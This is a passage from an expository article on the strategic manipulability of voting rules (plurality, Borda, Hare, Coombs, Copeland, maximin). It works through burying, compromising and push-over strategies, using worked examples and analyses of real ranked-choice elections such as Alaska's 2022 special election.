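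*Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* (Pritchard and Wilson, 2009) extended the analysis to very large electorates under impartial culture. The smallest successful coalition is roughly the winner's lead under plurality, and the lead in points divided by m − 2 under Borda, where m is the number of candidates. The lead typically grows only with the square root of the number of voters, so the coalition is a shrinking share of the electorate. The paper's formulas imply that Borda typically requires about 1.7 times as many manipulators as plurality with three candidates and 1.3 times as many with four. With five or more candidates, a rule that gives one point to each candidate in the top half of the ballot resists coalitions of every size better than Borda does. Pritchard and Wilson caution that impartial culture is least convincing when there are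 many candidates, because it makes all of them about equally popular.

### Comparing rules profile by profile

All these percentages depend on assumptions about how likely each kind of election is. In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski tried a test that needs no such assumptions. Under this test, one rule counts as more manipulable than another only if a single voter can manipulate it in every profile where a single voter can manipulate the other, and in some further profiles.

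They applied the test within two families of rules. The first gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. The second is a shortened Borda count, which gives k points for first place, k − 1 for second and so on, and nothing below k-th place. Plurality is the k = 1 case of both families, and the full Borda count is the longest version of the second.

No two rules in the first family can be ranked by manipulability, whatever the number of voters and candidates. In the second family, rules can be ranked only when there are exactly two voters. In that case, a longer count is more manipulable than a shorter one, though the full Borda count is an exception.

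Neither plurality nor Borda counts as more manipulable than the other, because each can be manipulated in an election where the other cannot. Suppose two voters rank B>A>C, one ranks A>B>C, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. Borda gives B five points and A four. The third voter can submit A>C>B, which ties A with B at four points and elects A. Under plurality she cannot change the result, because B has two of the three first places. The reverse happens in the 100-voter election if the names of A and B are swapped. Under plurality, one of the voters who put C first can switch to A, which forces a tie and elects A. Under Borda, no single voter can close the 26-point gap.

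The paper compares voting rules only within the same family, so despite its title, it doesn't rank approval voting against Borda. Its first family also fixes how many candidates each voter supports, whereas approval voting lets the voter decide.

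## Hare: compromising and the push-over strategy, but no burying

In the 100-voter election, 27 of the 49 A>B>C voters can elect A under Borda by moving B to last place. Under Hare, this has no effect even if all 49 do it. C has only three first-place votes and is eliminated first, so A and B meet in the last round. Hare never uses the second and third places on those 49 ballots, because A remains until the last round.

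### Why burying fails

Hare counts each ballot for the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. Suppose a voter prefers Q to the sincere winner W and moves W further down her ballot. As long as Q is in the race, her ballot counts for Q or for someone she ranks above Q, so W's position makes no difference. It can matter only after Q is eliminated, when Q can no longer win. The same is true of any other rearrangement of the candidates below Q.

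The voting theorist Douglas Woodall named the two halves of this guarantee. Later-no-harm means that adding lower choices to a ballot can never hurt a candidate already on it, and later-no-help means that doing so can never help one. Green-Armytage reports Woodall's proof that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy both, and adds that a similar proof shows that every such rule is vulnerable to burying in some profile. A rule immune to burying must therefore sometimes fail to elect a Condorcet winner, which gives voters a reason to compromise.

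With three candidates, then, the only lies that are any use under Hare are compromising and the push-over strategy.

### Compromising

Consider a new election with 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > B > C |
| 13 | B > A > C |
| 12 | B > C > A |
| 35 | C > B > A |

B has the fewest first places, 25, and is eliminated. Thirteen of B's ballots pass to A and 12 to C, so A wins by 53 to 47. But B is the Condorcet winner, and would have beaten A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 head to head. This pattern, in which a candidate in the middle loses first places to rivals on both sides, is called a centre squeeze.

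C's supporters end up with their last choice. If six of them put B first, B has 31 first-place votes to C's 29, so C is eliminated instead and B beats A by 60 to 40. If only five did so, B and C would tie for last place. More than six can safely switch. If all 35 do, B has 60 first-place votes and wins at once.

This works because a majority prefers B to A and can elect B by putting B first. So Hare, like plurality, is open to compromising whenever its winner is not a Condorcet winner, which includes every majority cycle, again leaving aside pairwise ties. Green-Armytage states that compromising succeeds under runoff or Hare only where it would also succeed under plurality.

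### The push-over strategy

In the next election it is A's supporters who have a reason to lie:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 46 | A > B > C |
| 28 | B > A > C |
| 26 | C > B > A |

C is eliminated first, all 26 of C's ballots transfer to B, and B beats A by 54 to 46. A would easily have beaten C. A's supporters can arrange that contest if enough of them, but not too many, rank C first so that C overtakes B. The table shows what happens as more of them submit C>A>B.

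| A voters who put C first | First places for A, B, C | Out first | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46, 28, 26 | C | B beats A, 54 to 46 |
| 3 | 43, 28, 29 | B | A beats C, 71 to 29 |
| 17 | 29, 28, 43 | B | A beats C, 57 to 43 |
| 19 | 27, 28, 45 | A | B beats C, 55 to 45 |
| 25 | 21, 28, 51 | A | C beats B, 51 to 49 |

A wins with three to 17 defectors. With 19, A is eliminated first and B wins, as B would have under honest voting. With 25, the defectors elect their own last choice. A group that can't control how many of its members defect therefore runs a risk that the compromisers in the previous example did not.

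The votes lent to C also stay with C while C is in the race, which makes planning harder when there are more candidates. To test whether a coalition can elect Q, Green-Armytage's program goes through every elimination order in which Q wins and checks round by round whether the coalition can force it, keeping track of the votes already committed. With m candidates there are (m − 1)! such orders, which is two for three candidates and 362,880 for ten.

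He also tried a much simpler plan, in which everyone who prefers Q to the winner ranks Q first and the winner last. This works in nearly all manipulable elections under most rules, but in only about two thirds of them under Hare. He suggests that many of the remaining cases need a push-over.

### When more votes make a candidate lose

The push-over strategy works because Hare is not monotonic. Under a monotonic rule, a winning candidate still wins if some voters move that candidate up their ballots. Miller (2012), in *Monotonicity Failure in IRV Elections with Three Candidates*, describes the problem in terms of first preferences, where a candidate can lose by getting more of them or win by getting fewer.

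Reversing the last example shows this. If three voters sincerely rank C>A>B, A has 43 first places, B has 28 and C has 29. B is eliminated, and A beats C by 71 to 29. But if A impresses those three voters during the campaign and they move A to first place, A has 46 first places and C has only 26. C is then eliminated instead of B, and A's added support leads to a loss to B by 54 to 46.

The extra votes hurt A only because they come from C, the opponent A could beat, and so change who reaches the last round. Researchers call this an upward monotonicity paradox. In the downward version, a losing candidate would have won with less support. A's supporters exploit this when some of them rank C first.

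### When no coalition can succeed

Hare resists coalitions better than the other rules in most comparisons, despite three weaknesses that might seem to invite manipulation: it can miss the Condorcet winner, it isn't monotonic, and a few votes can change the order of elimination. This is partly because Green-Armytage's one-third result applies to Hare as well as runoff: no coalition can dislodge a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of the first-place votes.

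Suppose B is such a candidate. B's supporters have no reason to defect, so B keeps more than a third of the votes in every round. As long as three or more candidates remain, the one in last place has at most a third. B therefore reaches the last round and wins it, because a majority prefers B to any opponent.

In the running election, the 49 A>B>C voters can't elect A under Hare, however they divide their votes. Eliminating B would require at least 48 votes each for A and C, but only 52 ballots don't have B first.

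Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, found a more general condition, the existence of a super Condorcet winner. A candidate W is a super Condorcet winner if, for every set K of two or more candidates that includes W, more than 1/|K| of voters rank W first among the candidates in K, where |K| is the number of candidates in K. For pairs, this means more than half the voters prefer W to the other candidate, so a super Condorcet winner is always a Condorcet winner.

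No coalition can eliminate a super Condorcet winner W under Hare. In every round where W and the coalition's candidate Q both remain, the voters who rank W first among the remaining candidates prefer W to Q, so they are not in the coalition and their ballots count for W. W therefore has more than the average number of votes and can't be last.

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, gives an example with 11 voters. Five rank B>A>C, four rank A>C>B and two rank C>A>B. A has four first places, which is fewer than B's five but more than a third of 11. A also beats B by six to five and C by nine to two, so A is a super Condorcet winner. Because A beats B head to head, B could win only if A went out in the first round. B and C would then each need at least four votes, but they have only seven between them.

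With three candidates, Durand's condition is the same as Green-Armytage's. With four or more, a super Condorcet winner can have less than a third of the first-place votes. Suppose there are ten voters for each of the 24 rankings of A, B, C and D, plus one extra voter who ranks A>B>C>D. Of the 241 voters, 61 put A first. When A and any two others remain, A has 81 votes, and against any single opponent A has 121. Each total is slightly above the average for its round, so Hare elects A and no coalition can prevent it, although 120 voters prefer B to A.

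Runoff does not protect A in this way. If 88 of those 120 voters put B first and the other 32 put C first, C has 62 votes, including 30 from voters outside the coalition. A has 61 and misses the final, where B beats C by 129 to 112. Runoff drops everyone except the top two at once, so the coalition only has to push A into third place, whereas under Hare it would have to make A last in some round.

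Hare can also be safe without a super Condorcet winner. Suppose 49 voters rank A>B>C, 32 rank B>C>A and 19 rank C>B>A. C is eliminated and B beats A by 51 to 49, but B has slightly less than a third of the first places. A's supporters can get B eliminated if 14 of them rank C first, but B's ballots then all pass to C, their last choice, who beats A. C's supporters are too few to change the result in their favor.

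Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Durand examined 10,044 profiles based on 162 real ones from a dataset named after FairVote. No coalition could manipulate Hare in 96.3 percent of them, and 96.2 percent had a super Condorcet winner. In a second dataset, based on Netflix data, the figures were 95.9 and 94.1 percent.

### Real elections that different ballots would have turned

Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 was a centre squeeze. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first-place votes, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,974 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by about three points. But the ballot records show that Begich was the Condorcet winner, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) recounts.

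*An Examination of Ranked-Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the full breakdown of the ballots, which shows that 34,078 voters ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third. If 2,583 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by roughly 88,000 votes to 79,000. Graham-Squire and McCune give the number as 5,400, but each voter who switches closes the gap between Palin and Begich by two votes, so about half as many are enough.

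The election was also non-monotonic. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated first and Peltola would have lost to Begich.

Graham-Squire and McCune searched 182 American elections in which no candidate had an initial majority. They found seven that voters could have manipulated by compromising and two that allowed a downward monotonicity paradox, and hence a push-over, with one election in both groups. Their program isn't guaranteed to find every case, but they also left out at least 100 elections that a candidate won with an initial majority of first places, which no coalition can manipulate.

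The ranges in the table below follow from their ballot counts. Except in Alaska, these are the counts when three candidates remained.

| Election | Hare winner | Possible winner | Strategy | Defectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | Peltola | Begich | Compromising | 2,583 or more |
| Burlington, mayor, 2009 | Kiss | Montroll | Compromising | 372 or more |
| Pierce County, executive, 2008 | McCarthy | Goings | Compromising | About 14,800 to 26,500 |
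| Minneapolis, Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | Gordon | Compromising | 113 or more |
| Minneapolis, Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | Arab | Push-over | 80 to 112 |
| San Francisco, District 7, 2020 | Melgar | Engardio | Push-over | 798 to 802 |

The other three elections were in Oakland (2010), Berkeley (2016) and another Minneapolis ward (2017). They resemble Pierce County, where compromising would fail if too many voters did it. A majority there preferred McCarthy to Goings, so Goings could win only if McCarthy was eliminated before the last round. Enough of Bunney's supporters had to switch to Goings to lift Goings above McCarthy, but not so many that Bunney fell below McCarthy.

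The San Francisco election shows how precise a push-over may need to be. Engardio led with 14,119 votes when three candidates remained, but lost the last round to Melgar. Some of his supporters could have switched their votes to Nguyen, who was in third place, so that Melgar was eliminated instead. This would have worked only with 798 to 802 defectors, a range nobody could hit on purpose. With 797, Nguyen would only have tied with Melgar for last place, and with 803, Engardio would only have tied with Nguyen in the last round.

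McCarthy and Melgar were both Condorcet winners, but their vote shares were slightly too low for the one-third result to protect them. McCarthy had 32.0 percent of the votes among the last three candidates, and Melgar had 31.8 percent.

In Minneapolis, overshooting would have been harmless. The election had a majority cycle, and *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021) presents it as the first documented American case of a downward monotonicity paradox. Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes in the last round. If 80 to 112 of the 908 voters who ranked Arab first, Gordon second and Worlobah third had put Gordon first, Worlobah would have been eliminated and Arab would have won. If 113 or more had done so, Gordon would have won, which these voters still preferred to a Worlobah win.

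Graham-Squire and McCune think voters could have foreseen this only in Alaska, where there were three well-known candidates and Palin was polarising. They point out that the same three ran again that November, along with a minor candidate, and Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. They take this as a sign that voters don't react strategically even when they have a recent election to learn from. It is a weak test, because Peltola was by then the Condorcet winner. Compromising could have taken Begich into the last round, but he would have lost to her.

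*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) accepts that few voters would try to engineer a monotonicity paradox, but still considers the paradox a concern because debates, endorsements, scandals and negative advertisements can trigger it unintentionally by moving votes between candidates. A candidate could lose because of a successful campaign, and nobody would notice unless they compared the ballots with what voters would have submitted earlier. This is a reason to care about monotonicity, but it isn't manipulation, because the voters are sincere.

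Larger collections of elections also suggest that a majority rarely has an opportunity to compromise. Of the 538 American ranked-choice elections in *BallotRank* (2026), two had no Condorcet winner, and Hare failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two others. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections, including some 2,000 political ones from the United States, Australia and Scotland. It rates both Hare and the rules that always elect a Condorcet winner as mostly resistant to undesirable strategic voting.

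*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examines how losing candidates in 52 Alaska and 54 New York City elections could have won with the fewest additional votes, and whether any of those votes should have gone to a rival. In Alaska, the best plan was always for candidates to add votes only for themselves. In New York, this held in all 54 elections for additions of up to at least 20 percent, and in 43 of them across the whole range tested. This suggests that helping a weak opponent is seldom the way to win with the fewest added votes. But a push-over strategy usually moves votes that a candidate already has, as Engardio's supporters could have done, so a test that only adds votes can miss it.

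## Coombs: burying a rival under last places

Burying fails under Hare, but Coombs eliminates the candidate with the most last places, so ranking a rival last counts directly toward eliminating them. In the 100-voter election, both rules elect B if everyone votes sincerely. No coalition can change the winner under Hare, but a coalition of 37 voters can under Coombs.

With sincere ballots, C has 73 last places, A has 27 and B has none. Suppose k of the 49 A>B>C voters submit A>C>B instead. B then has k last places and C has 73 − k, while A still has 27. If k is 36, C is eliminated first and B wins as before. If k is 37, B has one more last place than C and is eliminated, and A then beats C by 73 to 27. A also wins if all 49 take part, so the group doesn't have to limit how many of its members do so, as it would in a push-over under Hare.

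Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012) point out in *Eliminating the Weakest Link* that the game show *The Weakest Link* has a similar format. Players vote each round on whom to remove. Since the overall winner takes the whole jackpot, they have a reason to vote out strong players.

With more candidates, a coalition does best to put all its last places on the candidate it wants to eliminate next, and Green-Armytage uses this strategy to test whether Coombs can be manipulated. The coalition's members can all submit the same ballot, with the first target at the bottom, the second target just above and their own candidate at the top. Once the first target is eliminated, their last places move to the second, unlike a vote lent to a weak candidate under Hare.

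### When both camps bury

B's supporters can do the same to A. The 24 voters who rank B>A>C can submit B>C>A, which moves their last places from C to A.

| A>B>C voters who bury B | B>A>C voters who bury A | Last places for A, B, C | Out first | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27, 0, 73 | C | B beats A, 51 to 49 |
| 37 | 0 | 27, 37, 36 | B | A beats C, 73 to 27 |
| 37 | 11 | 38, 37, 25 | A | B beats C, 60 to 40 |
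| 0 | 24 | 51, 0, 49 | A | B beats C, 97 to 3 |
| 49 | 24 | 51, 49, 0 | A | C beats B, 52 to 48 |

If 37 of A's supporters bury B, 11 of B's supporters can save B by burying A. But if everyone in both groups buries the other side's candidate, C wins, even though only three voters put C first and all 73 voters who lied think C is the worst candidate. Borda also elects C from these ballots.

Burying A in advance is a fairly safe defence for B's supporters. If all 24 bury A, a majority of ballots have A last, and A can't win whatever A's supporters do. A's supporters should then vote sincerely and accept B, their second choice. C wins only if at least 48 of A's 49 supporters bury B, which could happen if each camp expects the other to vote sincerely.

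### Compromising without a majority stop

Without an early stop for a majority of first places, Coombs is immune to compromising.

Suppose W wins when everyone votes sincerely, and some voters who prefer Q to W move Q up their ballots. This only reorders the candidates above W. As long as W is in the race, the lowest remaining candidate on each of these ballots is either W or someone below W, so the change doesn't affect who is last. W stays in the race throughout the sincere count, so each round has the same last-place totals and eliminates the same candidate as before, and W wins again. This is the mirror image of the argument that burying fails under Hare.

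The immunity holds even when a majority would prefer someone else to the winner, as in this new election:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 24 | A > B > C |
| 18 | A > C > B |
| 10 | B > A > C |
| 22 | B > C > A |
| 12 | C > A > B |
| 14 | C > B > A |

A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 54 to 46 and C by 52 to 48. But Coombs eliminates A first, because A has 36 last places, against 34 for C and 30 for B. B then beats C by 56 to 44. If the 12 voters who rank C>A>B put A first, the result stays the same, because B is still last on their ballots.

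The 54 voters who prefer A to B can still elect A by all submitting A>C>B. B is then eliminated with at least 54 last places, and A beats C. Any majority can do this under Coombs, with any number of candidates. If its members submit identical ballots with Q at the top, the lowest remaining candidate on those ballots has more than half the last places in every round, so everyone but Q is eventually eliminated. A majority can therefore replace a winner despite Coombs's immunity to compromising, but it has to coordinate on whom to put last.

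A much smaller group can also elect A here. If three of the 18 A>C>B voters submit A>B>C, C has 37 last places to A's 36 and is eliminated, and A then beats B. These three voters defeat B, their last choice, by raising B to second place. This is possible because Coombs, like Hare, is not monotonic.

### What the majority stop changes

With the early stop, compromising can work because first places matter too. In the last election, A has 42 first places. If nine of the 12 C>A>B voters put A first, A has 51 and wins before anyone is eliminated. Like plurality and Hare, and again leaving aside pairwise ties, this version is vulnerable to compromising whenever its winner is not a Condorcet winner.

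In return, the early stop protects any candidate with a majority of first places. Without it, a small group can defeat a candidate whom most voters rank first. Suppose 100 voters choose among 12 candidates. W is the first choice of 89 voters and the second choice of the other 11, while Q is first for those 11 and second for the 89. The ten minor candidates have ten last places each. W wins if everyone votes sincerely. But if Q's 11 supporters move W to the bottom, W has 11 last places and no minor candidate has more than ten. W is then eliminated first, which leaves Q first on every ballot, whereas the early stop would have elected W before any elimination.

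In *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, Darlington (2018) describes the worst case for a voting rule as a landslide that a few strategic voters can overturn without knowing how others will vote, and he puts Borda and Coombs fairly close to it. Before running his simulations, he had guessed that Coombs was the best rule.

Davies and colleagues prove that either version can require far more manipulators than the other. The manipulators are the extra voters a candidate needs to win, given the ballots already cast. Their two constructions work for any number of minor candidates, and the examples here use ten.

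In the first, 20 ballots have been cast. Ten put A first and B second, and each minor candidate is last on one of these. The other ten put B first and A last. Suppose one more voter prefers a minor candidate but likes A better than B. If she votes sincerely, A is eliminated with ten last places and B wins. If she puts A first, A has 11 of the 21 first places and wins under the version with the early stop. Without the stop, her vote can't save A, because that would take at least nine extra voters who all put the same minor candidate last, even with ties broken in their favour.

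The second construction has 30 ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | A > minor candidates > B > C |
| 10 | B > A > minor candidates > C |
| 10 | C > B > A > minor candidates |

The minor candidates again take turns in each position. C goes out first with 20 last places, which leaves B with 20 of the 30 first places. With the early stop, B wins, and A would need ten extra voters to deny B a majority. Without the stop, B goes out next because B has ten last places, more than any other remaining candidate. A then has all 30 first places and wins without extra voters. B is the Condorcet winner, so the early stop gives the better result here.

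Studies of Coombs differ on whether they include the early stop, so a measurement made with one version doesn't automatically apply to the other. Green-Armytage, Durand and Darlington leave it out. Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2011) also omit it in *An individual manipulability of positional voting rules*, although they include one in their definition of Hare, where it makes no difference. Holliday and Pacuit include it for Coombs. Davies and colleagues reserve the name Coombs for the version with the stop, but prove that for either version, determining whether one voter can make a given candidate win is computationally hard in the worst case.

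### The case for Coombs, and whether it survives strategic voting

Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, argue that people who support Hare because it favours moderate candidates should like Coombs even more. They assume single-peaked preferences, meaning that the candidates fit on a line, as in the 100-voter election, and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. The median voter's favourite, M, is then the Condorcet winner, and they prove that Coombs always elects M if everyone votes sincerely.

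With single-peaked preferences, only the candidates at the two ends of the line can be last on a ballot. If M is between two remaining candidates, nobody puts M last. If M is at one end, a majority prefers M to the candidate at the other end and so puts that candidate last. Either way, M survives the round. The early stop makes no difference, because no other candidate can have a majority of first places while M is in the race.

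Hare has no such guarantee. In one of Grofman and Feld's examples, voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the candidates stand at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. The candidate at 50 has the most first places, with 21 percent. Hare eliminates the two outermost candidates first, and their votes pass to the candidates at 29 and 71, who then have 39.5 percent each. The candidate at 50 still has 21 percent, so Hare eliminates that candidate next, whereas Coombs elects that candidate.

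Grofman and Feld also cite a study by Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs of five elections at the American Psychological Association. The study filled in incomplete rankings in two ways, giving ten cases, all with a Condorcet winner. The Coombs method elected that winner in all ten, Hare in eight and plurality in five.

The guarantee depends on the shape of the preferences. If voters care about two issues, Coombs can eliminate a Condorcet winner who also has the most first places. Coombs can also fail to elect the Condorcet winner when voters dislike the middle option most. Grofman and Feld give the example of an American hawk during the Vietnam War who wanted all-out war but preferred withdrawal to muddling through. If everyone's preferences had this shape, Hare would always elect the Condorcet winner and Coombs might not. Grofman and Feld consider such preferences much rarer than single-peaked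 ones.

Robert Richie, of the organisation then campaigning for Hare in the United States, raised a different objection with Grofman and Feld, which was that a bland candidate in the middle may be the Condorcet winner despite having little real support. They accept that Coombs might elect such candidates more often than Hare does, because few voters rank them last.

The guarantee also fails when voters are strategic. In the 100-voter election, B is the middle candidate, yet 37 voters can get B eliminated by voting A>C>B. The proof relies on nobody ranking the middle candidate last, and these ballots rank B last.

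But B isn't always so vulnerable. Suppose three candidates stand on a line with A and C at the ends, B is the Condorcet winner, and A's supporters want to bury B. They have to give B more last places than A, whose last places they can't reduce, and more than C, whom the B>A>C voters still rank last. Burying therefore works only if A's supporters outnumber the voters who put A last and also outnumber the B>A>C voters. In the 100-voter election, A has 49 supporters, while these groups have 27 and 24 voters. The same condition applies to C's supporters, with A and C exchanged.

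This condition protects B in the centre-squeeze election used earlier for Hare, where 40 voters rank A>B>C, 13 rank B>A>C, 12 rank B>C>A and 35 rank C>B>A. Unlike Hare, Coombs elects B there, and no coalition can get a result it prefers. A's 40 supporters are fewer than the 47 voters who put A last, and C's 35 are fewer than the 53 who put C last. If A's supporters all bury B, A is eliminated first and C, their last choice, then beats B by 75 to 25. With three candidates on a line, Coombs therefore protects a middle candidate between two strong rivals, but not one who faces one strong rival and a weak third candidate.

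In the psychologists' elections, a coalition could have manipulated Hare in only one of the ten cases, and would have needed at least 35 members. The smallest successful coalition averaged 422 voters under Coombs and 424 under plurality. Its size varied much more under Coombs, with a standard deviation of 476 against 256, so in some cases a group far smaller than the average could have succeeded.

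Coalition size also doesn't measure how easily voters would think of the strategy. A candidate's supporters only have to put the most dangerous rival last, whereas a push-over requires them to vote for somebody else. Grofman and Feld call burying a more "natural" misrepresentation and think it more likely to happen in practice. They concede that Hare seems better at discouraging strategic voting, but still prefer Coombs for its record of electing Condorcet winners. That preference is hard to defend if voters are strategic, because the record comes from sincere ballots and Coombs is among the rules most vulnerable to burying in Green-Armytage's simulations.

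## Copeland and other pairwise-majority rules: burying to make a cycle

Grofman and Feld valued Coombs because it usually elects the Condorcet winner. Copeland and maximin always elect the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast, if there is one, so a coalition that wants someone else to win has to vote in a way that leaves no Condorcet winner.

### Why the winner must lose to a third candidate

Suppose W is the Condorcet winner and a coalition wants to elect Q. All its members prefer Q to W, so their sincere ballots already count for Q against W, and no false ballot from the coalition can reverse W's win over Q. The coalition must therefore make W lose to, or at least tie with, some third candidate X. Members who prefer W to X can help by ranking X above W, which is called burying.

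In the 100-voter election, B beats A by 51 to 49, and A's 49 supporters can't change that. But they can submit A>C>B to weaken B against C, a contest B wins by 97 to 3. The table shows each candidate's Copeland score and, for maximin, the largest number of voters opposing that candidate in any one contest.

| A>B>C voters who bury B | B against C | Copeland scores of A, B, C | Most voters against A, B, C | Copeland elects | Maximin elects |
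|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 to 3 | 0, +2, −2 | 51, 49, 97 | B | B |
| 47 | 50 to 50 | 0, +1, −1 | 51, 50, 73 | B | B |
| 48 | 49 to 51 | 0, 0, 0 | 51, 51, 73 | A, B, C tied | A, B tied |
| 49 | 48 to 52 | 0, 0, 0 | 51, 52, 73 | A, B, C tied | A |

With 48 buriers, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. Copeland ignores margins, so this cycle always gives a three-way tie, and the tie-break decides the winner. If C wins it, A's supporters have elected their last choice. Maximin does use margins. In A's worst result, 51 voters prefer B to A, and A's supporters can't change that. For A to win, at least 52 voters must rank C above B, so all 49 of A's supporters must bury B.

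Burying is less risky for them under maximin if everyone else votes sincerely. Veselova (2023), in *Information, interaction and manipulation in voting*, calls a group's manipulation unsafe if it could leave the group with a worse result than sincere voting when some members don't take part. Here, if one of the 49 drops out, A and B tie, and if more do, B wins as before.

A's supporters risk retaliation if they bury B. If all 24 B>A>C voters bury A in return, C beats A by 51 to 49 as well as beating B, and so wins under Copeland and maximin, as under Borda and Coombs. Under Coombs, the B>A>C voters can save B by burying A when only 37 of A's supporters have buried B. Under Copeland and maximin, they can't save B once there is a cycle, because they already rank B above both rivals. They can only threaten to elect C, their own last choice.

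The three C>B>A voters are better able to counter burying. If all 49 of A's supporters bury B, two of these three can put B first, which ties B and C at 50 to 50. B then wins under both rules.

### Compromising works only in a cycle

Those two voters are compromising, which works only because A's supporters have created a cycle. Green-Armytage proves that compromising always fails under a rule of this kind when the sincere ballots have a Condorcet winner.

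Suppose again that W is that winner, and that some voters who prefer Q to W move Q further up their ballots. Q was already above W on these ballots, so the contest between them doesn't change. Moving Q also doesn't change W's order relative to any other candidate, so W still beats everyone and wins.

In a cycle, by contrast, every candidate loses to someone, so if the rule elects W, a majority prefers some Q to W. If those voters all put Q first, Q beats every other candidate and wins. Pairwise ties aside, these rules are therefore open to compromising exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality, runoff and Hare are also open to it whenever they fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In Alaska's August 2022 election, for instance, Copeland or maximin would have elected Begich from the sincere ballots, and Palin's supporters would have had no need to compromise.

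A single voter can manipulate the result. Suppose three voters rank A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, which produces a majority cycle, and a tie-break elects A. The second voter likes A least. If she submits C>B>A instead, C beats both A and B by two to one and wins. The same manipulation works whichever candidate the tie-break favours, because each candidate is some voter's last choice. The course page *The Manipulability of Voting Systems* uses this example to show that every three-candidate rule is manipulable if it elects Condorcet winners and names a single winner from this cycle.

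If Copeland leaves the tie unbroken, the voter has replaced a three-way tie with a win for her second choice. This is a gain for a pessimist, but not by weak dominance, because she has also lost the chance that her favourite wins.

### Three candidates and an odd number of voters

With three candidates and an odd number of voters, in fact, nobody can ever gain by weak dominance under Copeland. An odd number rules out pairwise ties, so there is either a Condorcet winner, who wins alone, or a cycle, in which all three candidates tie. A false ballot could change the outcome in three ways:

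- **One sole winner replaces another.** This can't be a gain, because a voter who prefers Q to the Condorcet winner W can't make Q beat W.
- **A three-way tie replaces a sole winner.** The tie includes her last choice, so this could be a gain only if W was her last choice. But then she already ranks both other candidates above W and can't make W lose to either of them.
- **A sole winner replaces a three-way tie.** The new winner would have to be her favourite, since her favourite was among the old winners. But in the cycle her favourite loses to someone despite her vote, and she has no further vote to add.

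The argument also covers coalitions, because each step applies to all the members at once.

Optimists and pessimists can still gain. In the first of the five-voter elections used earlier to compare tests for ties, voter 1 turned a win for B, her second choice, into a three-way tie, which an optimist prefers. The voter in the three-voter cycle turned a three-way tie into a win for her second choice, which a pessimist prefers.

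Results from a published computer search agree with the proof. In *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson searched small three-candidate elections, breaking ties by a fair draw. They counted a change as a gain only if it raised the voter's expected value for every set of candidate values consistent with her ranking. For a choice between a sole winner and a three-way tie, this is equivalent to weak dominance. The table gives the percentage of profiles that a coalition of any size can manipulate.

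| Voters | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 6 | 33.7 | 42.4 |

Copeland's manipulability alternates between odd and even numbers of voters because an even number allows pairwise ties. Suppose one voter ranks A>B>C and the other B>A>C. A and B tie with each other and both beat C, so both win with a score of +1. If the first voter instead submits A>C>B, B only ties with C, so its score drops to 0 and A wins alone.

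The zeros depend on breaking ties at random, because a fixed tie-breaking order can turn a three-way tie into a win for the voter's favourite.

### Four or more candidates

With more candidates, a coalition can win outright under Copeland without help from a tie-break. Suppose two further candidates, D and E, who resemble C, join the 100-voter election:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | A > B > C > D > E |
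| 24 | B > A > C > D > E |
| 24 | B > E > D > C > A |
| 3 | C > D > E > B > A |

B still beats A by 51 to 49 and everyone else by 97 to 3. A beats C, D and E by 73 to 27 each. If A's supporters all move B to the bottom, C, D and E each beat B by 52 to 48, which leaves A with three wins and one loss.

That isn't quite enough, because if they all submit A>C>D>E>B, C beats B, D and E and ties with A. To avoid the tie, they need C, D and E to beat one another in a cycle. If 24 of them submit A>E>C>D>B and the other 25 submit A>D>E>C>B, then C beats D by 51 to 49, D beats E by 52 to 48, and E beats C by 73 to 27. C, D and E now have two wins and two losses each, and A wins outright. Durand uses such a cycle among the remaining candidates to show that Copeland is vulnerable with any number of candidates from five up.

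Burying to make a cycle takes more planning than burying under maximin, where all 49 voters could submit the same ballot. No single ranking can support all three pairwise wins in a cycle, so the coalition must use at least two rankings unless other voters already provide one of the wins.

With four candidates and an odd number of voters, the coalition's candidate Q can at best tie for first place against a Condorcet winner W. Q still loses to W, so it has at most two wins. The six pairwise contests produce six wins, so the other three candidates share at least four, and one of them must have at least two.

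With an even number of voters, the result depends on how Copeland scores a pairwise tie. In the election above without E, if 23 of A's supporters submit A>C>D>B and 26 submit A>D>C>B, C and D tie 50 to 50. Each has one win, one loss and one tie, and A wins with two wins and one loss. The manipulation works as long as a tie is worth less than a win, as it is in the usual wins-minus-losses score. If a tie counts as a full win, C and D have the same score as A.

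### When a Condorcet winner is safe

Some Condorcet winners win their contests so comfortably that no coalition can dislodge them. Durand gives three conditions for this, which protect different rules.

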